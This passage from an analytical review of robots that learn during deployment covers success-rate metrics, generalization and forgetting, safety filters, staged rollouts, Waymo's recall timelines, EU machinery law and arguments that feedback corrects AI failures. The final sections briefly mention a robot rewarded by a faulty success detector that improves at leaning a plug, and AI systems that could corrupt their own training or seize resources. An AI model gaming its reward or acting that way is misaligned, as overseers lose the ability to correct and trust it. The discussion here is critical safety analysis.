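A success rate depends on what counts as a success. In most tasks in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a third empty grasp in a row ends the attempt, and in the flower task moving the vase by more than 2 cm also counts as a failure. Under these strict rules, even the human operators failed about one attempt in five. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, let their robots retry up to eight times. Two success rates are comparable only if the rules on time, retries and order are the same. A success rate also counts a serious failure the same as a minor one.

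Throughput counts successful completions per hour, so it can rise while the robot gets less reliable. A robot that takes 60 seconds per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time completes 57 tasks an hour and fails three times. If it speeds up to 45 seconds and its success rate falls to 80%, it completes 64 tasks an hour and fails 16 times. That may be an improvement for a robot folding towels, but not for one handling glasses, which can break.

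Average time per attempt can make a more reliable robot look faster than it is. Wang and colleagues report that LWD cut the average time on long tasks by about 24 seconds, but that average includes failed attempts, capped at each task's time limit. Suppose every success takes 200 seconds and every failure runs to a limit of 300. Raising the success rate from 70% to 90% would then cut the average from 230 seconds to 210, even if the robot moved no faster. Wang and colleagues attribute their gain partly to less hesitation and fewer retries. That is plausible, but the average doesn't show how much of the gain came from the higher success rate instead.

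The time between interventions measures how much help a robot needs, and it is probably the figure that businesses running robots care about most. It depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. A patient supervisor steps in less often than a nervous one, and someone watching ten robots will miss problems that someone watching one would catch. The length of each intervention also matters. If the 96.4% autonomy of Ultra's warehouse robot is a share of time, an eight-hour shift would include about 17 minutes of human control, which could be one long intervention or a hundred ten-second ones.

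Failures per hour is the most useful of these measures for safety because it shows how often something goes wrong around the robot. However, it falls whenever the robot slows down or stands still. About a third of the 96 robots were idle on average, so including them would make the failure rate per robot-hour look about a third lower. Teams should count only working hours and should count serious failures separately from harmless ones.

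Endurance runs test whether performance stays stable over time, rather than how often a robot succeeds. *SOP* reports that its robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse. This is evidence of stability, but a robot that failed 10% of the time throughout the run would also show no decline.

### Whether the gains carry over to new conditions

Training on the job would be much more useful if it also improved the robot in conditions it hasn't encountered. Liu, Gao and colleagues tested this in simulation in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). They trained OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, to put objects on a plate. One version learned by copying 16,000 demonstrations, since adding more had stopped helping, and the other improved through reinforcement learning with PPO. Both trained on 16 objects and 16 tables, with varied positions. The tests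 then changed one thing at a time.

| Simulated test | Copying demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unseen table | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Unseen objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Robot starts in a new pose | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

Reinforcement learning scored higher in every row, but it also started higher, so a fairer comparison is how much of its training score each policy lost. With an unseen table, the copying policy lost 8% and the reinforcement learning policy lost 10%, so practice made no real difference. With a new starting pose, the copying policy lost 57% and the reinforcement learning policy lost 15%.

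Liu and colleagues suggest that trial and error took the arm through more positions and angles than the demonstrations did, so the policy learned to recover from failed grasps and shifted objects. Neither method taught the policy to cope with visual variation beyond that of the training tables. This fits the idea that practice exposes a policy to many situations caused by its own errors, but to changes in the room only if the robot practises in many rooms.

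The experiment covers one simple task, and a motion-planning program generated the demonstrations, so they may have lacked the variety of human demonstrations. The policies also trained on 16 tables, whereas a robot learning at a customer's site may train on only one.

*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning alone leaves visual weaknesses. After PPO fine-tuning, the VLAs OpenVLA and π0.5 averaged 77.9% and 46.3% success under unseen textures, lighting, target positions and clutter. Extra training objectives aimed at visual robustness raised these averages to 87.0% and 62.9%.

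A real-robot policy that specialises in its training conditions can lose most of its performance when those conditions change. In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a HIL-SERL policy to pick up an object and put it in a bowl. The policy succeeded in all 20 trials under training conditions, but in only 1 of 20 when the researchers changed the object and the background together, so the result does not show which change mattered more.

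The same experiment also tested a partial remedy. Xu and colleagues recorded the specialist at work and fine-tuned OpenVLA, a general model, on the recordings. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials under training conditions and 10 of 20 under the new conditions. In another task, they trained separate specialists to insert USB, Ethernet and VGA connectors, then fine-tuned OpenVLA on recordings from all three. On four types of connector absent from training, OpenVLA succeeded in 73 of 80 trials, compared with 49 for the best single specialist. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to produce good examples, then fine-tune a pre-trained model on them to keep its breadth, much as π0.7 learned from Physical Intelligence's specialists.

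Copying a fast specialist sometimes made the general model let go of the object too early, so it bounced out of the bowl. The specialist had learned to save time by releasing the object as soon as it cleared the rim, and the general model could not match its timing.

A policy can also lose skills it already had. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) fine-tuned a VLA on new tasks, which it then completed 93% of the time. Its success on tasks from an earlier stage of training fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and on six of them to zero. On a real two-armed robot, fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations of "Pick up the green cube" made the policy worse at following other instructions, because it came to rely on the camera images and less on the words. Mixing in recordings of the model's own earlier behaviour reduced the forgetting, though in one test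 it raised success on the old tasks only from 21.4% to 36.0%.

The evidence on forgetting is mixed. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when a model was fine-tuned on one set of real-robot demonstrations after another, but a model trained with a more careful procedure learned ten tasks in sequence. It also cites earlier work in which combining a pre-trained VLA with small updates and reinforcement learning avoided the problem. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is more optimistic, judging by its title. Forgetting seems to depend on the training procedure, so a team has to measure it, which it can do with little extra work by rerunning the old tasks after every update.

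There is little evidence from real robots that practised and then faced changed conditions. The 47.6% smaller drop that Zhou and colleagues report for ARHI is encouraging, but the figure is relative, and the robot may still fail too often to be useful. In its related-work survey, *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) describes the results of reinforcement learning on real robots as impressive for a fixed scene and objects, but questions whether such policies can stay general as the method scales up, especially since people have to guide the training.

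### Traps in comparisons

Developers usually test rival methods themselves, often with their own versions of the code. HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial its developers ran, averaged 81% to 84% success in the tests of UniIntervene and its successor, and never hung the decorative knot in the tests of SiLRI. The tasks differed, so these results could all be correct. But a method's own developers know how to tune it and tend to choose tasks that suit it. Luo and colleagues reduced one source of error in their tests of ReF-HIL by using the public code for all three rival methods, although they still had to adapt it to their own arm.

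Small changes to a rival method can greatly affect its results. The version of RLT in *Learning from Fleet Experience* could not alter the gripper commands of the underlying VLA, and in the phone-charging task it could adjust only the right arm. If the VLA closed the gripper too early or misplaced the left arm, this version could not directly correct the error. The paper's version of RECAP stopped after one round and used a separate, smaller value function for each task. In the LWD comparison, Wang and colleagues gave all the methods the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule for fairness, but a schedule that suits LWD may not suit RECAP. A more convincing comparison would first show that its copy of a rival method reproduces a result the method's inventors published.

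Partial credit makes a robot look closer to ready for deployment than it is. In one task at the REAL-I contest, held at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, a robot earned 3 points for grasping a bottle, 6 for passing it to the other hand and 6 for placing it on a conveyor belt. A robot that always dropped the bottle on the way to the belt would score 60% without ever completing the task. These points help engineers see where an attempt fails, but a customer needs to know how often the robot completes the whole task.

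Another mistake is to test several versions of a policy and report only the best score, which tends to overstate that version's true success rate. Suppose five versions all have a true success rate of 90%, and each gets 20 trials. There is a 48% chance that at least one will score 20 out of 20. Retesting the chosen version in fresh trials fixes this.

Test results also depend on the rooms and starting positions. *StageCraft* (2026) points out that researchers often evaluate VLAs in limited settings that closely match the training data. Developers who choose the trials can also unintentionally leave out awkward positions, because they know which ones the robot handles. In Nguyen and colleagues' field test at 124 sites, scores reached at most 13% without local training. This doesn't contradict the scores above 90% that developers report after practice, but it shows how much those scores may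 depend on the setting.

### Independent benchmarks

Several groups now run real-robot tests that other people's policies can enter. *RoboChallenge* (2025) introduced a large public platform with standard tabletop tasks. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports results on 11 of them with one type of arm. Its own model succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.7% for π0.5. On the platform's progress score, which gives partial credit, they earned 54.5 and 27.6. LWD's starting policy, a fine-tuned π0.5, scored 0.76 on tasks that LWD's developers had set up. The tasks and scoring differ too much to compare these results directly, but it is clearly hard to tell much about a model's reliability from its name alone.

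Other projects aim to make real tests cheaper and easier to repeat. Huang and colleagues designed VLA-REPLICA as a low-cost bench that other laboratories can reproduce, and *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) runs tests in parallel on a farm of inexpensive arms. The main benefit of cheaper trials would be to make larger samples affordable, since a few hundred attempts per policy would narrow the intervals considerably.

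The REAL-I contest tested conditions closer to deployment. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages: simulation, real robots, and a final with the same three industrial tasks at a new location. All teams used the same type of two-armed humanoid and could train only on the organisers' recordings. The move changed the lighting, table layout and object positions, as a move to a client's site would, though nobody deliberately made the final harder.

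Simulation scores were a poor guide to results in the final. Among the six teams whose scores the paper lists, the two best in simulation earned 94% and 93% of the available points there but only 35% and 39% in the final, the two lowest results. The weakest team in simulation, with 37%, came third in the final with 62%. The winning team took its policy from the earlier real-robot stage and fine-tuned it on roughly a hundred recordings from the new site. To limit overfitting, it held out the unusually long and short recordings and chose the version of the policy that best predicted the actions in them. Such checks on recorded data help catch overfitting, but the contest also showed that they are poor predictors of success on the robot.

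REAL-I and the field test at 124 sites both scored policies trained on fixed recordings, so neither can show whether robots that learn during deployment become more reliable. A benchmark to test this would give every method the same number of robot-hours and human-hours at an unfamiliar site. An outside team would then run the trials, some on a held-out robot and some with objects left out of training.

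## Preventing harm during learning and fixing failures quickly

Benchmarks score a policy after training, but a robot that is still learning tries movements nobody has tested. In a fleet, a new policy can be running on every robot within a minute of its release. Teams therefore need safety limits that hold whatever the policy does, and a way to catch a bad update before it reaches the whole fleet.

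### Physical limits

Limiting speed greatly reduces the harm a robot arm can do while learning, because the arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. An arm with an effective moving mass of 4 kg carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second.

Compliant control, such as HIL-SERL's capped spring, also limits force. Luo and colleagues wanted their controller to be safe enough for the policy to explore with random movements, but they use the cap only for contact tasks, such as inserting a memory card. In fast tasks, such as flipping an object in a pan, the policy commands forces directly and the controller does not correct the resulting acceleration.

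A force limit can protect the object the arm touches without preventing harm that follows from the contact. A push of 10 newtons may do a motherboard no harm and still knock over a cup of tea. In LWD's long tasks, the robots handled hot water and cut up fruit, and hot water or a blade can injure someone with little or no force.

A work zone keeps people out of the arm's reach, using either a permanent fence or a floor scanner that stops the robot when someone approaches. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to brake. The arm travels 25 cm in that time, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 64 cm, so the scanner has to trigger while they are at least 89 cm apart. Reinforcement learning tends to make robots faster, so a zone large enough before practice may be too small afterwards unless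 the controller caps the speed.

A person with a stop button is a slower safeguard. The operator in the Sirius experiments took about two seconds to react to a mistake, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in that time. Stopping is also not always safe, because a robot that freezes while holding a tilted kettle will keep pouring.

### Filters that change unsafe commands

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and alters any command that would break a rule. One common type, the control barrier function, can limit how fast the arm approaches a boundary:

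speed towards the boundary ≤ k × distance to the boundary

With k = 2 per second, an arm 10 cm from the boundary may approach it at up to 0.2 metres per second, and an arm 2 cm away at up to 0.04. If the policy outputs 0.5 metres per second, the filter substitutes the highest speed allowed. It does not change movement along the boundary. The arm slows down as it gets closer and, in principle, never crosses.

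A safety filter works only for boundaries that the system knows about. It can keep the robot away from a fixed table edge, but it cannot protect a hand that the cameras miss. Filters also complicate the training data. If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second and the filter reduces this to 0.2, the replay buffer has to record 0.2. Otherwise the critic learns that the faster movement was harmless.

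### Limits on the update

Some methods limit how far training can move the policy. SiLRI and BEE keep it near what a person would do, and LWD keeps it near its frozen reference policy. With LWD's λ of 2 and critic scores between 0 and 1, its update formula implies that

0.61 ≤ new probability of a movement / starting probability ≤ 1.65

If the starting policy swings an arm through a spot where a shopper might stand in 1% of its movements, the ideal new policy would do so in 0.6% to 1.65%. The limit stops an update from making a rare, dangerous movement common, but it also stops practice from eliminating one. Real training only approximates the formula, so the actual policy may fall outside this range.

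Wang and colleagues take other precautions with updates. They score each movement with two critics and use the lower estimate, which makes the policy less likely to favor an overrated movement. Their robots also fetch a new policy only after finishing an episode. Neither precaution checks whether a particular movement could hurt someone, and the team acknowledges that its framework does not model safety during execution. The protection they describe during a movement is an operator who can take over.

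These studies mostly report success rates, which reveal little about how often practice causes damage.

### When an update makes every robot worse

Several policies described earlier got worse after further training, sometimes because of a small change in settings. On one test bench, this wastes an afternoon, but across a fleet it can quickly cause many failures. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* finished about 1,440 episodes an hour with a policy that failed less than 2% of the time. If an update had raised the failure rate to 10%, failures would have increased from about 24 an hour to 144.

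The best-documented example of a harmful update comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' behavior. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it. The car then drove past while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

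The older feature had not caused this problem before, and the new prediction method may have worked well in most traffic. The fault came from combining the two, so testing the new method alone could have missed it. By mid-September most of the fleet had the update, and the fault eventually affected 3,067 cars.

### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release limits how many robots a bad update can reach:

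1. The team runs the new policy through regression tests, a fixed set of old tasks and previously fixed failures. If the policy fails a test that the old one passed, the release stops.
2. A few robots run the new policy under close supervision while the others keep the old one.
3. The team compares the two groups over the same hours and counts serious failures separately.
4. If the new policy does well, the team extends it to more robots in steps. Every robot keeps a copy of the old version so that it can switch back quickly.
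5. Each robot logs its software version, camera images and commands throughout, so that engineers can trace a failure to an update.

Comparing the two policies can take a long time. Suppose the old policy succeeds 98% of the time, and five robots try the new one, each finishing 15 episodes an hour. If the new policy succeeds only 90% of the time, the team needs about 134 episodes with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which takes the five robots under two hours. If it succeeds 97% of the time, the team needs about 3,800 episodes with each policy, or 51 hours. Even a careful trial will miss small declines, and it provides little evidence about rare accidents.

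LWD sends out a new policy every 50 training steps, which leaves no time for such a trial. A company could instead update a supervised training fleet continuously and send its customers' robots only occasional, tested versions. Customers would wait longer for retrained policies, but their robots would no longer run untested ones.

Switching back to the old policy may not remove the cause of a problem. If someone marked failed episodes as successes, those episodes are still in the replay buffer and the next update will train on them again, so the team also has to find and delete them. Switching back also doesn't fix a fault that the earlier versions already had, as in the second Waymo case below.

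### How quickly Waymo fixed two known faults

Waymo's cars provide the most public evidence on how long a company takes to fix known faults in its robots. Waymo's engineers diagnose each fault and change the software, whereas LWD's robots learn directly from their own attempts. US law requires Waymo to report defects, so many of the dates of faults and fixes are public. A recall in these cases is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy. Waymo owns the cars and updates them itself.

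| | Passing stopped school buses | Entering closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| First known event | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 |
| Software fix rolled out | 5–17 November 2025 | 16–29 June 2026 |
| Recall filed | 10 December 2025 | 2 July 2026 |
| Recurrence | Incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November 2026, and three on 9 November |
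| Official response | NHTSA opened a review of the fix on 6 November 2026 | California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 |
| Status in late November 2026 | Review under way | Second recall filed on 19 November, software fix unfinished |

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. The company linked this event to the fault only later. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the last car received it on 17 November, 56 days after the first event.

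The decision took 38 of those days and the staged rollout took 12, so faster training would not have shortened most of the delay. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so it covered roughly 16 million miles over the eight weeks. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and Waymo reported no collisions from it.

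Austin's school district documented 19 violations and wanted a quicker remedy, so it asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so.

Violations continued after the fix. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining the January incidents in Austin, which happened about eight weeks after the last car received the new software. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it reviewed came after the fix. The fix could still have prevented many violations, because the faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between then and the review. If the fleet drove the same distance every week,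 slightly more violations would occur after the fix than before it even if the fix prevented 80% of them.

NHTSA's review will look for the causes of the later incidents, which may differ from the cause Waymo fixed. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations cover only the violations that police pursue, so they are a weak measure of how often the cars still pass school buses.

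On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo, the company then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Some failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The affected software dated back to March 2022, so Waymo had no sound earlier version to restore.

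Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and finished rolling out new software six weeks later. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents by 6 November and another three on 9 November. A day later, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

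California's regulator called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo has attributed the latest events to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries from them. These events may have a different cause from the earlier ones, but the danger to road workers is the same.

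Waymo contained the May problem in a day because it could take cars off freeways without knowing why they had failed. In the autumn, it let incidents continue for more than five weeks before taking cars off freeways nationwide. It also restricted its cars because of flooded roads. According to NHTSA, all affected cars had tighter weather limits by 20 April 2026, while Waymo was still developing a full remedy. A company running robot arms could similarly withdraw one task or one type of object while it works on the policy.

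Fixes can also be quick. On 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall, Waymo finished updating how its cars respond to police directing traffic. But the update came after a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. The company also says its technology drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries, according to Claims Journal.

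These results could hold even if particular faults were fixed slowly. A crash rate averages over all driving, and very little driving involves a stopped school bus or a closed lane. Both faults also produced violations without collisions, which a crash rate does not count. The rate would therefore not have revealed the danger to workers in a closed lane.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA recorded one injury. The crash did not involve the school-bus fault, and the agency is investigating it separately.

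### Rules for machines that learn after sale

US recalls address defects after they appear, while the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, requires more of this work before sale. The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* explains. Older guides may give 14 January, which the EU has since corrected.

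The regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, quotes the rule that a manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise later from this intended evolution, if they are foreseeable at the time of sale. A robot maker would have to consider policies that do not exist yet and so cannot be tested, but it can show that its controller will limit the arm's force and speed and keep it inside its work zone under any policy.

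The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the regulation's high-risk list includes self-evolving components that use machine learning to ensure safety. These need an assessment by an independent body, according to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*. A learned detector that stops the arm when a person approaches would probably need this assessment, but a policy that folds shirts probably would not. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to let the policy learn and keep the safety system fixed.

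The regulation also defines "substantial modification" of a machine already on the market, which includes digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing one. A customer who fine-tunes a robot for a job its maker never intended could be making such a modification. Baker McKenzie advises that people who modify machines will have to assess the risk.

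The AI-specific requirements are less settled. The EU's AI Act would have applied its rules for high-risk systems directly to machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. AI in machinery now comes mainly under the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add the missing AI safeguards to it.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that although manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. In their example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The forklift keeps no record that would show the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

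## The argument that feedback corrects failures before they become dangerous

Optimists about AI safety expect some failures, as do the engineers who fence off work zones and release software in stages as a precaution. The optimists argue that developers learn something from every failure in deployment, and that people who can retrain a system will correct its small failures before a large one happens. Robots that learn on the job are a practical test of this argument, because they keep meeting unfamiliar conditions and their developers do retrain them.

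### What the optimists claim

The popular version of this argument compares developers with evolution. Humans evolved a taste for sweet food and sex because these once led to surviving children. In a modern environment, people with the same tastes eat ice cream and use birth control. According to the argument, evolution could not retrain humans when their surroundings changed, but a developer can retrain a deployed system whenever it misbehaves.

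The published claims are narrower. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to people who expect AI abilities to jump suddenly and the methods that kept AI systems well behaved to stop working at that point. Pope argues that evolution is a poor guide to AI development, partly because evolution never corrects a person who is learning the wrong things. He is comparing evolution with AI training, and his case does not rest on repairing deployed systems. He also denies that humans were trained in one environment and deployed in another. Because people learn throughout life from their own rewards and sensations, he treats ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs on different data.

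On that account, modern humans kept learning in a new environment, but from a reward signal that no longer matched what evolution was selecting for. Similarly, the charger robot whose success detector accepts a leaning plug retrains constantly and gets better at leaning the plug, so retraining helps only if the reward signal is right.

The claim about feedback comes from *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose's 2023 essay against a moratorium on AI research. Belrose argues that nobody gets a complex system exactly right on the first try, so safety depends on a loop in which people evaluate behaviour accurately, choose a correction and apply it. Developers can correct a neural network far more precisely than parents can correct a child, because they can read and change every weight. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which small change to each weight would most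 improve the behaviour.

Belrose says the loop depends on AI abilities growing gradually, so that people can use well-tested systems from one generation to help align the next (make it do what people intend). If a few systems suddenly became far more capable, people would have little time to evaluate them or step in. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from that case.

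In "AI is easy to control" (2023), Pope and Belrose put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%. One of their reasons is that developers can reset an AI system's memory and repeat an experiment exactly, which no psychologist can do with a person. Steven Byrnes quotes their piece at length in a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on a different kind of feedback. They argue that organisations trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long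 before giving it more important tasks. They add that careless companies lose out in the market. Cruise, which put driverless cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence, and they think this was a big part of why it fell behind.

### The low-stakes bound

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has worked out conditions under which retraining would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

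Suppose a system makes T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the expected outcome if it makes decision y at step t and behaves ideally from then on. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change this outcome, and let k be the retraining delay, counted in decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves ideally throughout, to the order of

ρ k √T

A day's work might have an expected value of 100. One mistake lowers this to 98, the next decision loses nothing, and another mistake lowers it to 97. Each figure is the expected value if all later decisions are ideal, so the losses of 2 and 1 add up to the total loss of 3 without double counting. A system that learns to keep the loss from each decision small therefore keeps its total loss small.

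The √T comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system trains on examples as they arrive. For convex problems, where every downhill step leads towards the best solution, the theory guarantees that the total loss grows no faster than √T. A hundred times as many decisions therefore produce at most about ten times the loss, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The system may do badly for a while after conditions change, but it recovers with training. Neural networks are not convex, and Christiano gives only an informal argument that they will behave similarly.

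The bound depends heavily on the delay. Suppose each episode of the 96-robot fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* counts as one decision. The fleet finished 9,834 episodes in a day, so a week's delay makes k about 69,000. Ignoring the constant, the bound exceeds the loss from failing every episode until T is larger than k², which would take this fleet more than 1,300 years. With a five-minute delay, k is about 120 and the bound falls below that loss after a day and a half.

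Treating each week of episodes as one decision gives a tighter bound of ρ√(kT). Even with this bound, the guaranteed average loss takes 100 weeks to fall to a tenth of the worst case. These guarantees cover the worst possible sequence of events, and real fleets have improved much faster. For example, LWD's robots did so in four hours.

Christiano assumes low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem, which is finding an objective that rewards the right behaviour. The assumption excludes the other part, handling rare catastrophes, by definition. For example, it rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. He also thinks a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong if it deteriorated through thousands of small changes that people could not understand.

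### Expected harm before a fix

If a fault occurs in one episode in 10,000 and the fleet runs 9,834 episodes a day, the fault has a 63% chance of occurring on any given day. If the fix takes a week, it will occur about seven times in the meantime. That is a minor expense if the fault crushes a box each time, but if it kills someone each time, the company would and should shut down.

Counting the first occurrence as well, the expected harm from one fault is

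harm = c × (1 + p × n × d)

where c is the cost of one failure, p is the chance of it in each episode, n is the number of episodes a day and d is the number of days from the first failure until the failures stop.

| Chance per episode | Average wait for the first failure | Repeats if the fix takes a week | Repeats if the failures stop within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Under a day | 69 | 10 |
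| 1 in 10,000 | 1 day | 7 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 102 days | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.8 years | 0.007 | 0.001 |

In the first two rows, most of the harm comes from repeated failures, and a faster fix prevents most of it. In the last two, nearly all the harm comes from the first failure, which retraining afterwards cannot prevent, so a fleet that corrected itself within seconds would do hardly better than one that took a week.

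Rare faults also add up. If the fleet had 100 different faults, each with a one-in-10-million chance per episode, a new fault would appear about every ten days at first. Even if each fault were corrected perfectly after it first occurred, the fleet would eventually have 100 accidents.

The best argument that feedback will correct failures in time is that accidents usually have harmless precursors. Suppose a robot arm swings into a walkway in one episode out of 10,000, and a person is standing there one time in 1,000. A collision has a one-in-10-million chance per episode, but a fleet running 10,000 episodes a day will see the swing about once a day. If someone records the first swing as a failure and the fix takes a week, the arm swings about eight times, with a 0.8% chance of hitting anyone. If nobody counts a swing that hits no one as a failure, the first warning is an injury. The argument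 therefore depends heavily on what people choose to record.

### Noticing the failure

Physical failures, such as a robot dropping a mug, are often easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails and hurts someone, people can usually attribute the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act.

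Feedback can still omit failures that are obvious to everyone in the room. Many of these systems learn from a single label per episode, which records whether the robot finished the task. If a robot knocks over a cup of tea while packing a phone correctly, the operator labels the episode a success unless someone has decided beforehand that spills count against it. With that label, Collective Experience Learning would put the episode in the buffer for the whole fleet to copy, and LWD would reward it like any other success.

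Small changes in a failure rate are even harder to notice. Amazon needed two million picks to show that its adjusted picks were slightly more likely to lift two packages at once. A company with a few dozen robots would not notice a change that small, which would matter if the failure were serious.

### What one failure costs

In the published robot experiments, a failure nearly always does little harm. The robot drops a cable or folds a shirt badly, somebody resets the scene, and the next episode begins. Where something could break, engineers cap the force. These low stakes come from how people set up the workplace, so they don't carry over with the policy to a new setting. The same shirt-folding policy could run behind a fence or in a living room with a toddler in it. DAgger's guarantee also depends on the surroundings. Its u term, which measures how much one wrong action can add to the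 total loss, can grow as large as the episode length if nobody can undo the mistake.

Robots that share a policy also tend to fail together. If an update makes the policy misread wet floors, every robot that meets one that morning may make the same mistake. Christiano's product ρk is roughly the damage a system can do before retraining. Adding robots shortens the wait for the first failure, but it raises the number of repeats by the same factor unless the delay before retraining also shrinks. Ten fleets of 96 robots would repeat the one-in-10,000 fault about 69 times in a week.

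Narayanan and Kapoor's staged trust is meant to limit the harm from early failures. A robot would have to handle towels reliably before it moved on to glasses, and glasses before it moved on to hot water. But the deployment gap is a reason to doubt that a good record in one setting will carry over to the next. The performance of *SEVO*'s bottle-picking policy, for example, collapsed on a white floor. To be safe, a company would have to repeat the trial period at each new site, and few customers will want to pay for that.

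### How quickly the fix comes

SOP and LWD can both deliver a new policy to a robot within about a minute, but deciding what to deliver takes longer. With a 56-day delay, like the one for Waymo's school-bus fix, the one-in-10,000 fault would recur about 55 times.

The harm formula uses the time until the failures stop, and withdrawing a task, as Waymo did with freeway driving, stops them without any retraining. A company that withdraws a task at the first serious failure can then fix the problem slowly and carefully. Withdrawal is commercially difficult because it disappoints customers, and a company has the most reason to hesitate when it still has little evidence.

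Retraining quickly also leaves less time for tests before release, and the optimist argument needs fixes that are both fast and well tested.

### What else the fix changes

Pope considers whether advances in AI abilities would undo earlier alignment work. He compares a list of alignment techniques with eleven recent advances and expects some interference, but nothing catastrophic between any pair. He thinks ordinary engineering should be able to handle the interference, and he urges developers to measure it.

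Measurements on robots are less reassuring. Some VLAs have forgotten old tasks while learning new ones, and an update introduced the Waymo school-bus fault. More careful training can avoid much of this damage, but teams will miss it unless they check for it.

Suppose each fix introduces a new fault with probability q, and fixing that fault carries the same risk. Each original fault then leads to an average of 1/(1 − q) faults, including the original. That is 1.25 faults when q = 0.2 and 2 when q = 0.5. The cycle of fixes still ends if q stays below 1, but the new faults may be more serious than the old ones. The robot studies do not measure q, although a company with good logs could estimate it.

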